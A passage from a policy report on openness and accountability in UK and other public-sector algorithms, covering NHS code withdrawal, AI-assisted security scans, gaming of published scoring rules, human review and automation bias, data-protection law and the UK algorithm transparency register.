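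Other parts of government were still opening code. In September the housing ministry published the code of its system for managing data on Homes for Ukraine, which places Ukrainian refugees with British hosts. *Moving Share Homes for Ukraine data's code to open source* (Stevens, 2026) gives the usual reason, that other public bodies can reuse the software instead of building their own. The ministry keeps code private when security requires it.

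Little of the code that the NHS withdrew seems to make decisions about patients. Näder mentions code and documentation for GP services, vaccination and screening, standards for exchanging data, and the analytical code behind health statistics. The analytical code is a particular loss because Goldacre and Morley wanted the NHS to publish such code so that others could check its figures. It is also an unlikely target for attackers, since outsiders usually can't break in through an analysis that staff run on an internal computer.

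### What scans of public code have found

Findings from later in the year make NHS England's worries look more reasonable. *Researchers ‘god-tier’ flaws and leaked credentials in UK government’s open source codebases* (Kobie, 2026) describes a scan by the security company ControlPlane that found problems in two-thirds of 349 codebases from 33 public bodies. The researcher, Chris Nesbitt-Smith, used the commercial Claude models Opus and Sonnet, without needing a restricted model like Mythos.

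The government had been scanning its own public code too. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, its account of the first pilot, reports that teams from nine organisations made 407 findings in a month. Some were critical weaknesses that could have let people bypass a login or reach private data. The teams spent £13,000 on the AI models, or about £32 per finding, and an attacker could presumably run a similar search for a similar price. Chapman (2026), in *Project Dromos*, reports a total of 1,352 findings from two pilots, in 548 repositories across 18 departments. The government says it has fixed all the critical ones and has no evidence that anyone exploited them.

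Attackers will soon have better tools. AISI found that GLM-5.2, the most capable downloadable model, was four to seven months behind the best closed models on cybersecurity tasks. Kimmich and John conclude that a decision to withhold code based on what one restricted model can do will soon be out of date. But there is more reason to hide code once more attackers have such a model. Kimmich and John argue more convincingly that the weaknesses stay in the software until somebody fixes them, and that attackers can find many of them without the code.

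### Which weaknesses publication caused

The ControlPlane figure includes both leaked passwords and ordinary flaws in programs. Publishing code causes the leaks, but it only makes the flaws easier to find.

The Planning Inspectorate, which decides planning appeals, published a working login credential along with its code and left it public for 18 months. ControlPlane confirmed that the credential gave access to all of the inspectorate's SharePoint sites, which hold shared documents. Publication caused this exposure, but the inspectorate could have published the same code without the credential. Government guidance says teams should never store credentials in a repository, even a private one.

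The government's pilot also found a critical weakness in a public repository's automatic processes, which responded to contributions from strangers. Outsiders could not have exploited it if the repository had been private, or if the department had published a copy that people could read but not contribute to.

An ordinary programming mistake exists whether or not anyone publishes the code. Attackers may find it sooner in public code, but so may the people who want to fix it. Nesbitt-Smith could scan the 349 codebases because they were open. The government's teams found that they could give public code to outside AI companies with very little extra review because departments had checked it before publication, although those checks had evidently missed many mistakes.

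The available figures cannot show whether open code is less secure than closed code. That would require running the same scan on similar closed systems, which might turn out to be worse because fewer people have looked at them. The government planned to include closed code in its second pilot, so it may already have the results. Chapman notes that the government has not broken down the 1,352 findings by severity or department. *A study of cybersecurity literature on open-source software and AI* (Vasudevan, Piazza and colleagues, 2026), a review carried out for the government, reported significant gaps in the academic evidence. Of the 14,561 records screened, only 43 met the review's criteria.

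Decision algorithms are easier to publish safely than whole online services. A table of QRISK3's coefficients contains no passwords or instructions for reaching a hospital's computers. The NHS can publish such a formula separately from the software that handles patients' records. Security is therefore a weak reason for withholding how a score works, even where it is a good reason for keeping some of the surrounding code private.

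### When a known rule invites gaming

Computer scientists study gaming under the name strategic classification. In the model in Moritz Hardt and colleagues' *Strategic Classification* (2016), a decision-maker announces a rule, and people then change their data if the better result is worth the effort or expense to them. A sensible decision-maker expects this and designs the rule for the data people will submit once they know it.

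If staff check some of the data, a person who is thinking of cheating can work out:

expected gain = (1 − q) × v − q × p − c

Here v is the value of the better result, c is the cost of faking the data, q is the chance that a check catches the fake, and p is the penalty. Cheating is worthwhile only if the total is above zero.

In the earlier home-visit example, patients needed three points, which they could get for age, emergency admissions, heart failure and living alone. Suppose a man has two points, lives with his daughter, and values a visit at £80. The hospital already has his date of birth and admissions. To fake heart failure, he would have to mislead a doctor and get through a heart scan, and he would value avoiding that time and trouble at far more than £80. But he can easily say that he lives alone. If he values avoiding the worry of lying at £10 and nobody checks, he gains £70.

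A published score would therefore have one weak item out of four. The hospital could check that item by ringing the patient's home or asking his GP. If these checks caught nine false claims in ten, his expected gain from a false claim would be 0.1 × £80 − £10 = −£2, even without a penalty.

The hospital could instead assume that many patients will lie, and require four points. This would exclude the man, but also the widow from the earlier example, who really does live alone and has exactly three points. Smitha Milli and colleagues showed in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2019) that when an institution makes its rule harder to game, it also becomes harder for people who deserve a good result to get one, and that this burden can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups.

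Secrecy may not solve the problem, because people can learn about a rule from its results. A patient who finds that ticking "chest pain" on an online triage form gets him a call the same day can tell his neighbours. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), by Ganesh Ghalme and colleagues, adds this kind of learning to the model. When people have to guess the rule, the decision-maker finds it harder to predict how they will change their data, and its decisions can be less accurate than if it had published the rule. This result is theoretical and holds only under certain conditions, but it means that a public body cannot assume secrecy makes its decisions better.

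### When secrecy is justified

Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg, two law professors, think that public bodies and companies exaggerate the danger. In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019), they argue that people can game an algorithm only in a narrow range of situations, even if its owner discloses a lot about it. To judge the risk, they would look at how closely the data match what the decision-maker cares about, how easily people can alter the data, and whether altering them would lead to a wrong decision.

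Blood pressure and smoking both count towards a QRISK3 score. A smoker who learns this and quits will get a lower score, correctly, because she has also lowered her risk. A patient cannot change what a mole looks like to get a better result from DERM, and would have no reason to want a wrong one. A waiting-list score that relied on patients' own reports of pain would be much easier to exploit, because pain is hard to verify and exaggerating it would move a patient ahead of someone in greater need.

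Professionals often have more opportunity to game a medical algorithm than patients do, because they record the data and choose the treatment. Before March 2002, American patients in intensive care moved up the liver waiting list, and transplant centres decided which of their patients went into intensive care. *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market* (Snyder, 2010) reports that centres used intensive care less once it no longer affected priority, and that the fall was steepest where several centres competed for livers. It found no sign that the mix of patients had changed.

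Nobody could have kept the old rule secret, because every centre had to know how the list worked. The new system ranked most patients by a public formula that is based on blood tests and is harder to manipulate. The NHS liver score also no longer counts hospital stays for patients without cancer, so UK hospitals cannot raise those patients' scores by admitting them.

Colombia provides the clearest measured case of gaming after disclosure. Its government surveyed households and gave each a poverty score from 0 to 100. Families below a cut-off of 47 qualified for subsidised health insurance and other help. Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover found in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2011) that after the government released the formula to local officials in the late 1990s, an unusual number of scores began to appear just below the cut-off, and far fewer just above it. The effect was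 larger in places with more competitive mayoral elections, which suggests that politicians were using the benefits to win support.

This is strong evidence that disclosure can lead to gaming, but the formula had gone to officials, not the general public. The same officials organised the surveys, so they could work out how a family's answers affected its score and change them. Publishing the formula more widely might have helped outsiders spot the manipulation. A government that uses such a score needs somebody independent to check the answers, especially those that put a family just inside the limit.

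### Limits that trigger a check

Secrecy is most useful when a rule decides whom staff will investigate. Suppose a hospital refunds patients' travel costs and asks for receipts only when they claim £50 or more. A man who knows the limit can pay £20, claim £49 and keep the extra £29, knowing he won't be asked for a receipt. If the limit is secret, he has to guess how much he can safely claim, and a wrong guess could lead to a £200 penalty.

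Spanish tax officials monitor companies more closely once they report more than €6 million in yearly revenue. In *Under the Radar* (2018), Miguel Almunia and David Lopez-Rodriguez found more companies than expected reporting just under that amount, and concluded that companies were avoiding the stricter checks.

The hospital could get a similar benefit without secrecy by making some of its checks random. It could announce that it checks every claim of £50 or more and one in five of the smaller ones. The man's expected gain from claiming £49 would then be

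0.8 × £29 − 0.2 × £200 = −£16.80

Even someone who had not travelled at all could expect to lose slightly by claiming £49. However, random checks take up more of the hospital's staff time and require more honest patients to keep their receipts. Some public bodies will reasonably prefer a secret limit, or will combine one with random checks.

### What a public body can keep back

A public body can publish an algorithm's logic while keeping sensitive details private. In the travel example, the program could contain the instruction "ask for a receipt if the claim is at or above the limit" and read the limit from a separate private file. Anyone could then see that the check depends on the size of the claim and not on the patient's age or postcode. The Government Digital Service already expects teams to leave credentials, internal network addresses and sensitive security settings out of public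 code.

| Part of the system | Publish it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, points and coefficients of a readable score | Yes | People need them to contest a result |
| Threshold for getting a benefit or treatment | Yes | It is part of the rule that decides their case |
| Threshold for checking a claim | Not while it is in use, if people could easily stay below it | It helps dishonest claimants more than honest ones |
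| Passwords and other credentials | Never | They let intruders in and explain no decision |
| Live configuration, such as internal addresses | Usually not | It helps intruders and rarely affects the result |

Public bodies should not treat every number in a program as sensitive configuration. The wrong drug-use weight in OXREC was a single number, and the Dutch inspectors could show the public it was wrong because the correct one had already been published. If a hospital published the form of a score but not its coefficients, outsiders would find this kind of mistake much harder to detect.

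Somebody outside the organisation also needs to see what it withholds. The Dutch government used a system called SyRI, which combined personal data from different agencies to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. It kept the risk model secret, partly because people might change their behaviour if they knew what the model looked for. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but the government had not given them enough information to check how the system worked or whether it discriminated.

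An auditor could have examined SyRI's model in confidence and published how often it wrongly flagged people from different groups. A public body can also keep the limit in a checking rule secret only while that limit is in use. When it changes the limit, it can publish the old limit, with figures on whom staff investigated because of it and how often they found anything wrong.

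## Whether a human reviewer makes up for an opaque tool

Public bodies that keep a tool's workings private often say that the tool only advises and that an accountable person decides. The Wisconsin judges reasoned this way when they upheld Eric Loomis's sentence, and so did Spain's National Court when it called BOSCO a mere tool. If they are right, it matters less that nobody can understand the software, because a doctor or official who knows the case will catch its mistakes.

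How much a reviewer helps depends on how often she rejects the software's wrong advice and how often she rejects its right advice. Suppose the software proposes 1,000 refusals of treatment, and 100 of them are wrong. The reviewer overturns 40 of the wrong ones, but also 5 per cent of the other 900. That leaves 60 patients wrongly refused and 45 treatments approved against the rules, or 105 mistakes instead of 100. Most patients would still prefer this result. A reviewer who agrees with everything corrects none of the 100 mistakes and may be blamed for them.

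### Medicare's prior-approval pilot

Medicare is the American public health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some disabled people. Traditional Medicare has mostly let doctors treat patients without advance approval. In January 2026 the agency that runs Medicare, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), began requiring approval for some treatments in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot, called Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR), covers 13 services that the government considers prone to fraud or misuse, including steroid injections in the spine (Tahir, 2026, *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*).

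Technology companies handle the requests. Under CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025), software can approve a request by itself, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. The patient's doctor can then resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with a clinician at the company. A doctor can also treat the patient without submitting a request, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays. GAO's *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), a legal decision by the audit office of Congress, explains that the contractor that pays Medicare's bills follows the company's decision on whether to approve or deny such a claim.

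CMS at least has a clinician review decisions where a mistake would deny someone care. DERM lacks this safeguard for most patients, because it can take a patient off the urgent cancer pathway without a dermatologist looking at the case.

The companies' pay gives them a reason to refuse. Each company receives a percentage of what Medicare saves, which CMS works out roughly like this:

payment = company's percentage × refusals that stand × average past claim × (1 − usual refusal rate)

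The last term removes the refusals that Medicare's ordinary contractors would have made anyway. In an invented example, the company's share is 10 per cent, the average claim is $1,000, and the contractors used to refuse 3 per cent of claims. The company earns $97 for each refusal that stands and nothing for an approval.

CMS holds back the payment for up to a year if the doctor resubmits the request, and takes it back if she wins an appeal. CMS also points out in a question-and-answer sheet that a company is paid only once per patient and bears the cost of every resubmission, which should encourage it to get the first answer right. These safeguards work only if somebody contests the refusal. If doctors gave up on half of the wrong refusals in the example, the company would still earn an average of $48.50 per wrong refusal, before costs.

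### What the pilot's records show

Much of the public evidence about the pilot comes from a lawsuit. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS for records in March, arguing that the public lacked the information to judge whether the pilot had adequate safeguards (EFF, 2026). CMS has since released its agreements with the six companies, its guide to their quality scores, status reports and the applications of 66 companies. EFF says little is known about how the algorithms work or what data the companies trained them on.

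The released guide shows that a low quality score cuts a company's pay by only 5 to 10 per cent, according to EFF. Two companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix Health, refused more than it approved. The companies were supposed to answer within 72 hours but missed that limit for a significant number of requests, one of which went unanswered for 83 days.

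CMS noticed some of these problems early. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter. It took responsibility for the backlog and said it had fixed most of the causes. Virtix had sent blank or incomplete letters, and CMS questioned its pattern of denials. Hanson notes that the letters do not establish that anyone lost necessary care.

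The clearest account of the effect on patients comes from Washington state, where Virtix reviews the requests. *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, from Senator Maria Cantwell's office, reports that the University of Washington's hospitals waited 15 to 20 days for answers that used to take one to three. In a survey of 16 hospitals, procedures that used to take about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks. Hospitals also complained of refusals that did not match the clinical criteria and gave no clear reason. Cantwell opposes the pilot, and hospitals lose income when Medicare refuses a treatment, so both had reason to stress the failures.

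One of the patients in her report, Michael Edgerly, is a 78-year-old former mailman with severe back pain. The company refused his injection on 4 March and approved it on 30 March, more than seven weeks after the first application. In the meantime he could not drive or leave the house. Under CMS's rules, a clinician should have reviewed the refusal, but that requirement did not prevent it, and he got the injection only after his doctor appealed.

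Human review looks more effective in Texas. According to Washington Post Intelligence figures cited in PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*, about 62 per cent of requests there are approved on first submission and 84 per cent after a physician at the company, Cohere Health, has reviewed them. The physicians therefore approved about 22 of every 38 requests that had not passed at first, so they did more than agree with the software. Some of those approvals may have come from paperwork that arrived later, though, rather than from disagreement.

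The remaining 16 per cent is about twice the refusal rate in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare, where insurers approve more than 92 per cent of requests. The comparison is rough because CMS chose treatments it already suspected doctors of overusing. Texas Medical Association's *WISeR’s Texas Administrators Coordinate with TMA to Ease Transition* adds that a doctor who asks to discuss a case will speak to a Cohere physician in the same specialty, and that a separate contractor hears appeals.

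The most useful figure would be how often clinicians overrule the software when it suggests a refusal. CMS's application document lists refusals, reversals, processing times and appeals among the things CMS may measure, but it does not list this rate. *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026) reports that lawmakers have asked for related figures, including how many refusals were overturned after a discussion between clinicians.

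### Australian assessors who cannot change the result

WISeR's clinicians can disagree with the software, but in Australia's aged-care system, a person gathers the facts and an algorithm uses them to determine the level of funding.

Australia's Support at Home scheme, which began in November 2025, pays for services such as nursing, cleaning and meals to help older people stay in their own homes. An assessor records the person's needs in a standard questionnaire, the Integrated Assessment Tool. An algorithm then uses the answers to place the person in one of eight funding levels, which were worth from about A$11,000 to A$78,000 a year when the scheme started. Guardian Australia has reported that assessors, including nurses, cannot override the level even when they think it is too low. They can check that they entered the answers correctly, and the older person can ask for a formal review.

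The assessor may not have seen the home either. Weisenberger (2026), in *The robot decides. The algorithms taking charge of our health*, reports that one in four Australians now being assessed for aged care will never meet their assessor. An assessor on the telephone cannot see that the fridge is empty, or that a man who says he manages the stairs does not.

The government has planned something similar for the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people. In December 2025 Guardian Australia reported that a computer program would generate people's support plans from a structured assessment, and that staff would have no discretion to amend them.

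From 2015, Australia's Robodebt scheme estimated people's fortnightly earnings by averaging their yearly income, and wrongly told hundreds of thousands of benefit claimants that they owed money. A royal commission into the scheme recommended in 2023 that anyone affected by an automated decision have a clear route to a review, that departments explain the process in plain language, and that the business rules and algorithms be made available to independent experts. A right to review is not enough by itself. In aged care, for example, if the algorithm gave too little weight to dementia, a reviewer who reran it with the same answers would get the same level.

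### How often people follow wrong advice

Automation bias occurs when people follow a machine's wrong advice although they could have known better. Several experiments have measured it in clinicians by giving them advice that contained deliberate mistakes.

Kate Goddard and colleagues (2014) gave 26 NHS GPs 20 prescribing scenarios. In each, the GPs chose a prescription, saw a computer's advice, and could then change their choice. The advice was wrong in 30 per cent of the scenarios. After seeing it, GPs changed a wrong prescription to a right one in about 13 per cent of cases, and a right one to a wrong one in about 5 per cent. The advice therefore helped on balance, but it also caused errors that the GPs would not have made alone.

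The effect can be much larger when the image is hard to judge. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers deliberately gave wrong suggestions for 12 of the 40 mammograms in the main set.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
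| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| A lot | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group got fewer than half of those 12 mammograms right, though some may have been difficult anyway. A hospital therefore could not count on its senior radiologists to correct a faulty tool's errors.

Training does not seem to remove the problem. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to check its answers. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. The group given correct advice scored 84.9 per cent. The group given advice with deliberate errors in three cases scored 73.3 per cent, although the doctors were free to ignore the advice.

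The best evidence for the defence comes from child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A program shows them a risk score for each report. For a time a technical fault made some scores wrong, and nobody had told the staff. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) compared those scores with the correct ones and found that staff were less likely to follow the program when its score was wrong. These were real decisions, and the staff could read the family's records and had heard what the caller said, whereas clinicians in the experiments with planted errors usually had little more than the image or a short written case.

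People may also defer to advice from humans as readily as to advice from machines. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) found that Dutch civil servants followed an algorithm's prediction no more readily than the same prediction from a human expert. They ran the experiment soon after a national scandal over an algorithm used in childcare benefits, which may have made civil servants warier of algorithms than usual.

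Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. A public body that buys a tool because it outperforms its staff therefore cannot assume that having those staff review its output will improve the decisions. If the tool is worse than the staff, using it may make their decisions worse.

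### Whether explanations helped

There is only poor evidence that clinicians are less likely to follow bad advice when they can see the reasons for it.

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. Without help, the clinicians diagnosed 73 per cent of cases correctly. When they saw predictions from a model deliberately biased, for example, towards diagnosing pneumonia in older patients, they got about 62 per cent right. Some clinicians also saw a saliency map, which highlighted parts of the X-ray. It could have exposed the bias, since the highlighted parts were often irrelevant, such as bone. Those clinicians got 64 per cent right, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

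Drew Prinster and colleagues (2024) tested two kinds of explanation with 220 physicians reading chest X-rays, either marking the relevant area on the image or showing similar past cases. When the AI was right, physicians who saw the marked area were correct 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 85.3 per cent for those who saw past cases. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 23.6 and 26.1 per cent. Marking the area made physicians more willing to accept good advice but did not help them reject bad advice. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from explanations across their 106 experiments.

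Explanations of opaque tools are mostly produced after the fact, and Rudin would expect them to mislead. A readable model avoids that problem, but Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who could see such a model's workings were worse at noticing its large mistakes. Explanations still matter to patients, who may know that a fact about them is wrong, but they give a hospital little reason to trust its reviewers to catch errors.

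### When the law treats a decision as automated

Data-protection law gives people more rights when no human is properly involved in a decision, so public bodies have an incentive to say that one is. Article 22 of the GDPR gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on her. The exceptions are decisions that she has explicitly consented to, that are necessary for a contract with her, or that a law with suitable safeguards authorises.

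The EU Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A German woman had been refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the lender made the decision. Accepting that argument could have left the woman without an explanation from either company, because the lender could not explain the score and the agency had officially made no decision. The ruling could also apply to a supplier to an EU public body if officials nearly always follow its tool. The court's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling on explanations concerns the same kind of decision.

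An automated decision still falls under Article 22 if a person merely signs it off. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the cases of drivers whom Uber had removed from its app for suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown that their role was more than symbolic.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the UK's rule on solely automated decisions, with effect from February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it, and organisations must consider how far profiling produced the result when they judge this. They may make most significant decisions this way if they tell the person about the decision and let her comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene.

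The Act is stricter about sensitive information, which includes health data. To make a significant automated decision using such data, an organisation still needs either the person's explicit consent or a substantial public interest and a contract or law that supports the decision. Nearly every NHS tool that affects treatment uses health data, so whether a GP's quick look counts as meaningful human involvement matters more to the NHS than to a company deciding on mobile phone contracts. A tool that takes patients off a pathway with no clinician involved needs a firm legal basis.

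Article 86 of the EU's AI Act applies even when a human is involved in the decision. If an organisation bases a decision on output from certain high-risk systems, and a person thinks the decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the organisation for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The systems include those that public bodies use to judge eligibility for benefits and healthcare, and those that triage emergency patients. Many medical devices are high-risk under another part of the Act and fall outside this right, so it might cover a program that rations home care but not a model that reads scans.

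For an opaque tool that officially only advises, Article 86 of the EU AI Act is better designed than the UK Act. The UK Act's safeguards for automated decisions stop applying once a person is meaningfully involved, even if the software's output swayed that person. Article 86 would still entitle the patient to an explanation. But the organisation using the system must provide it, and a hospital that knows only the score would need the supplier's help to do so.

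### What a reviewer needs

The Allegheny staff did well partly because they had information that did not come from the program. A reviewer needs the original records, and preferably a chance to speak to the person concerned. She also needs to know how often the tool is wrong and for which patients. She should make her own judgement before seeing the tool's output. In an experiment with about 200 online volunteers, Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that measures such as this one reduced blind agreement with an AI more than explanations did. The volunteers liked those measures less, and staff in a busy clinic probably would too.

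Before signing a contract, a buyer can more easily check whether reviewers will have enough time. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months with the help of a computer system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said the system sped up payment for routine tests. If reading a file properly takes ten minutes, a clinician can review 42 refusals in a seven-hour day. Under a contract for 200 a day, the clinician would have about two minutes for each.

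The reviewer also needs authority to override the tool's result without being penalised. Australian aged-care assessors reportedly have no such authority. WISeR's clinicians formally have it, but they review refusals for companies that earn money when refusals stand. CMS could remove that conflict of interest by paying the companies a fixed fee for each request, whatever the decision, and it wouldn't need to learn anything about their algorithms to do so.

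Finally, the public body should record what the tool advised, what the reviewer decided and why. If reviewers reject only 1 per cent of the advice, that could mean that the tool is very accurate or that they aren't checking it. To find out, the body can occasionally add test cases with advice it knows to be wrong, and stop them before they affect a patient. If reviewers catch 20 of 50 planted errors, they probably miss more than half of real errors that are equally hard to spot.

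The body should repeat such tests, because people can lose a skill they seldom use. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without it, they found at least one precancerous growth in 22.4 per cent of examinations, down from 28.4 per cent before the AI was introduced. The study was not randomised, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the fall. If the AI caused the fall, a hospital that relies on its doctors to catch the AI's mistakes will find them less able to do so the longer they use it.

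## What public algorithm registers require and what they reveal

Patients and reporters need to know that a hospital uses a tool before they can ask how well its reviewers catch the tool's mistakes. Many governments therefore keep an algorithm register, a public list of the algorithms they use, giving the same basic facts about each. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened the first city registers in September 2020, and by 2024 an international survey had found 69 active registers, according to *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026).

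The UK's register follows the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), a template the government first published in November 2021. The standard was voluntary for public bodies until February 2024, when the government made it compulsory for central government.

### Who has to publish, and about what

The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) covers all government departments, as well as executive agencies and non-departmental public bodies that provide services to the public or regularly deal with it. These bodies must publish a record for any algorithmic tool that interacts directly with the public, such as a chatbot, or that has a "significant influence" on decisions affecting people.

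A tool can have significant influence by scoring or sorting cases for an official who makes the final decision. A department therefore cannot avoid the duty by pointing to a human reviewer, as it sometimes can under data-protection law. The policy also covers ordinary statistical models. Whether a tool needs a record depends on how the body uses it. Software that turns handwriting into text needs one if it reads application forms, where a misread word could lose somebody a benefit, but not if it reads old archives. The duty begins when the body pilots the tool, and the body should mark the record as retired when it stops using the tool.

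Models that forecast overall demand for a service are usually exempt, because they do not decide anything about individuals.

### Where the NHS stands

Several of the policy's examples come from medicine, including software that helps doctors read X-rays, software that decides the order of medical appointments, and QCovid, which the government used in February 2021 to add patients to the list of people it advised to shield from COVID-19. But most organisations that use medical software have no duty to publish.

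The policy names the health department but not NHS England, hospital trusts or GP practices, so whether it covers them depends on its definitions.

| Body | Does it have to publish? |
|---|---|
| Department of Health and Social Care | Yes, and it was in the first group of departments to do so |
| NHS England | Apparently yes, as a non-departmental public body that serves the public |
| NHS trusts | Apparently not, because they are neither departments, executive agencies nor non-departmental public bodies |
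| GP practices | Apparently not, because most are private partnerships with NHS contracts |

The government recommends the standard to the rest of the public sector and has said since 2024 that it intends to extend the duty over time. In 2025 it announced that it would merge NHS England into the health department, which would bring NHS England under the duty but not the trusts. A trust can therefore use DERM to take patients off the urgent cancer pathway without publishing a record.

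Few NHS trusts seem to have volunteered records. The entries in the UK government's register, *Algorithmic transparency records*, can be filtered by organisation, and the options include NHS England and the health department but no trust or GP practice. The list of options is incomplete, though. It omits the Met Office, which has a record, so it could also omit a trust that has one.

Some of the health entries concern minor tools. NHS England registered software that moderates patients' online ratings and reviews. NICE has a record for a tool that helps its staff search its guidance, according to Computer Weekly's *Latest list of AI in government decision-making published*.

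The standard is also voluntary elsewhere. In Wales, a commission on AI in health and social care has endorsed it, according to the Welsh Government's *AI Commission Health and Social Care endorses Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS)* (2024). Police forces do not have to use it either, and they had submitted only two records when the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology answered a freedom of information request on the subject in its *Response*.

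The policy leaves out small bodies partly to spare them the work. Most teams need three to five hours to write a record once they have the information, according to the guidance in the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023). That is little work for a hospital that is delegating cancer referrals to an algorithm. But it would be wasteful for 6,000 GP practices to spend perhaps 24,000 hours describing the same online triage product. A single national record listing the practices that use the product would give patients the same information with far less work.

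### What a record contains

The template has two tiers. The first is a short description for the general public, with a contact address. The second is much more detailed and is meant for journalists, campaigners and other public bodies. The guidance gives the example of an invented council that uses an algorithm to allocate about 3,000 secondary school places a year.

QCovid was one of the first health tools to get a record. The Department for Health and Social Care and NHS Digital's *QCovid algorithm* (2022) gives the tool's name and then a description, which must cover how the tool works, how it fits into the decision, what problem it solves and why its use is justified. The record appeared in June 2022, 16 months after the tool helped decide who should shield, though the template for it did not exist until nine months after that decision.

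DERM shows what the template could bring out about a private supplier's product. If a trust chose to publish a record, it would have to fill in something like this:

| Part of the template | What the trust would need to write about DERM | Who has the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Description | That it sorts images of skin lesions, and what happens to patients it judges benign | The trust |
| Owner and supplier | The senior person responsible, Skin Analytics' role, how the trust bought the tool, and the company's access to patient data | The trust |
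| Rationale | The expected benefit, how staff handled referrals before, and what else the trust considered | The trust |
| Decision process | How many patients it assesses, which of them a dermatologist also reviews, and how a patient can challenge a result | The trust |
| Model | The type of model, its version, its inputs and outputs, and how well it performs | Mostly the supplier |
| Data | What images the company trained it on, how many there were, and whether they represent the trust's patients | The supplier |
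| Risks | What could go wrong, what the trust does about it, and a summary of or link to its impact assessments | Both |

The trust could complete the first four rows without asking the company for any information it considers secret. A patient could learn from those rows alone whether a doctor had looked at her mole, which she may not otherwise know.

The rows about the model and data depend on how carefully someone fills them in. The guidance suggests about two sentences on the training data, and the entry on the model's design need only give the general type, such as a neural network. A body that has tested for bias should report results for different groups of people, but it can choose how to measure performance. The template does not require a hospital to test a model on its own patients, so an NHS hospital with Epic's first sepsis model could have copied in the company's flattering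 performance figures.

A record also describes the tool that officials believe they are running. The Dutch probation service would have written that OXREC used the published formula, because nobody there knew that programmers had swapped two versions of the formula. A field for the model's output might have helped more with the American care-management score, since an entry of "predicted cost" would at least have given critics a starting point.

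In May 2025 the Government Digital Service issued a fourth version of the template, which separates the data used to build a model from the data the model processes in daily use. The new version also works better for language models and other products that public bodies buy ready-made, according to the service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025).

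### What departments may withhold

The exemptions follow the Freedom of Information Act. Officials are supposed to imagine that someone has requested the complete record. If they would release all of it, they publish all of it. If they would redact part, they leave that part out or describe it more vaguely, and the policy recommends marking an empty field "EXEMPT" with a reason. If they would refuse even to confirm that the tool exists, they publish nothing.

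HMRC took that last position with the tax adviser Tom Elsbury until a tribunal overruled it. Under the register's rules, officials could have reached the same wrong conclusion without anyone outside noticing. A person who suspects a record is missing has to make a freedom of information request and, if necessary, take it to a tribunal as Elsbury did.

The policy is stricter about commercial secrets. It warns departments against using that exemption too broadly. It expects suppliers who want government work to accept the register's level of openness, and tells buyers to say so when they invite bids. Suppliers have little to fear, because the template requires much less disclosure than publishing code or weights would. The guidance suggests that officials go through the questions with reluctant suppliers to show them this.

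According to the guidance, obscurity is "a weak cyber security defence", and if such general facts put a tool at risk, the tool probably has weaknesses that need fixing anyway. The Government Digital Service took much the same view of security in its dispute with NHS England over public code.

### No penalty for leaving a tool out

The scope policy contains no fine or other penalty. The main pressure to publish comes from the spending approval that departments need for large or risky digital projects. Under the UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025), a department seeking this approval must explain how it is meeting the commitment to publish. A department that says it is not meeting the commitment must explain why, but its project is not automatically rejected.

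The duty is also set by government policy, not law. After the government's 2023 white paper on AI, an MP asked about the case for a statutory duty. The reply, reproduced on the website Parallel Parliament, was that the standard was still evolving. A statute alone would not guarantee compliance, as France's weakly enforced publication law shows.

### How the register has grown

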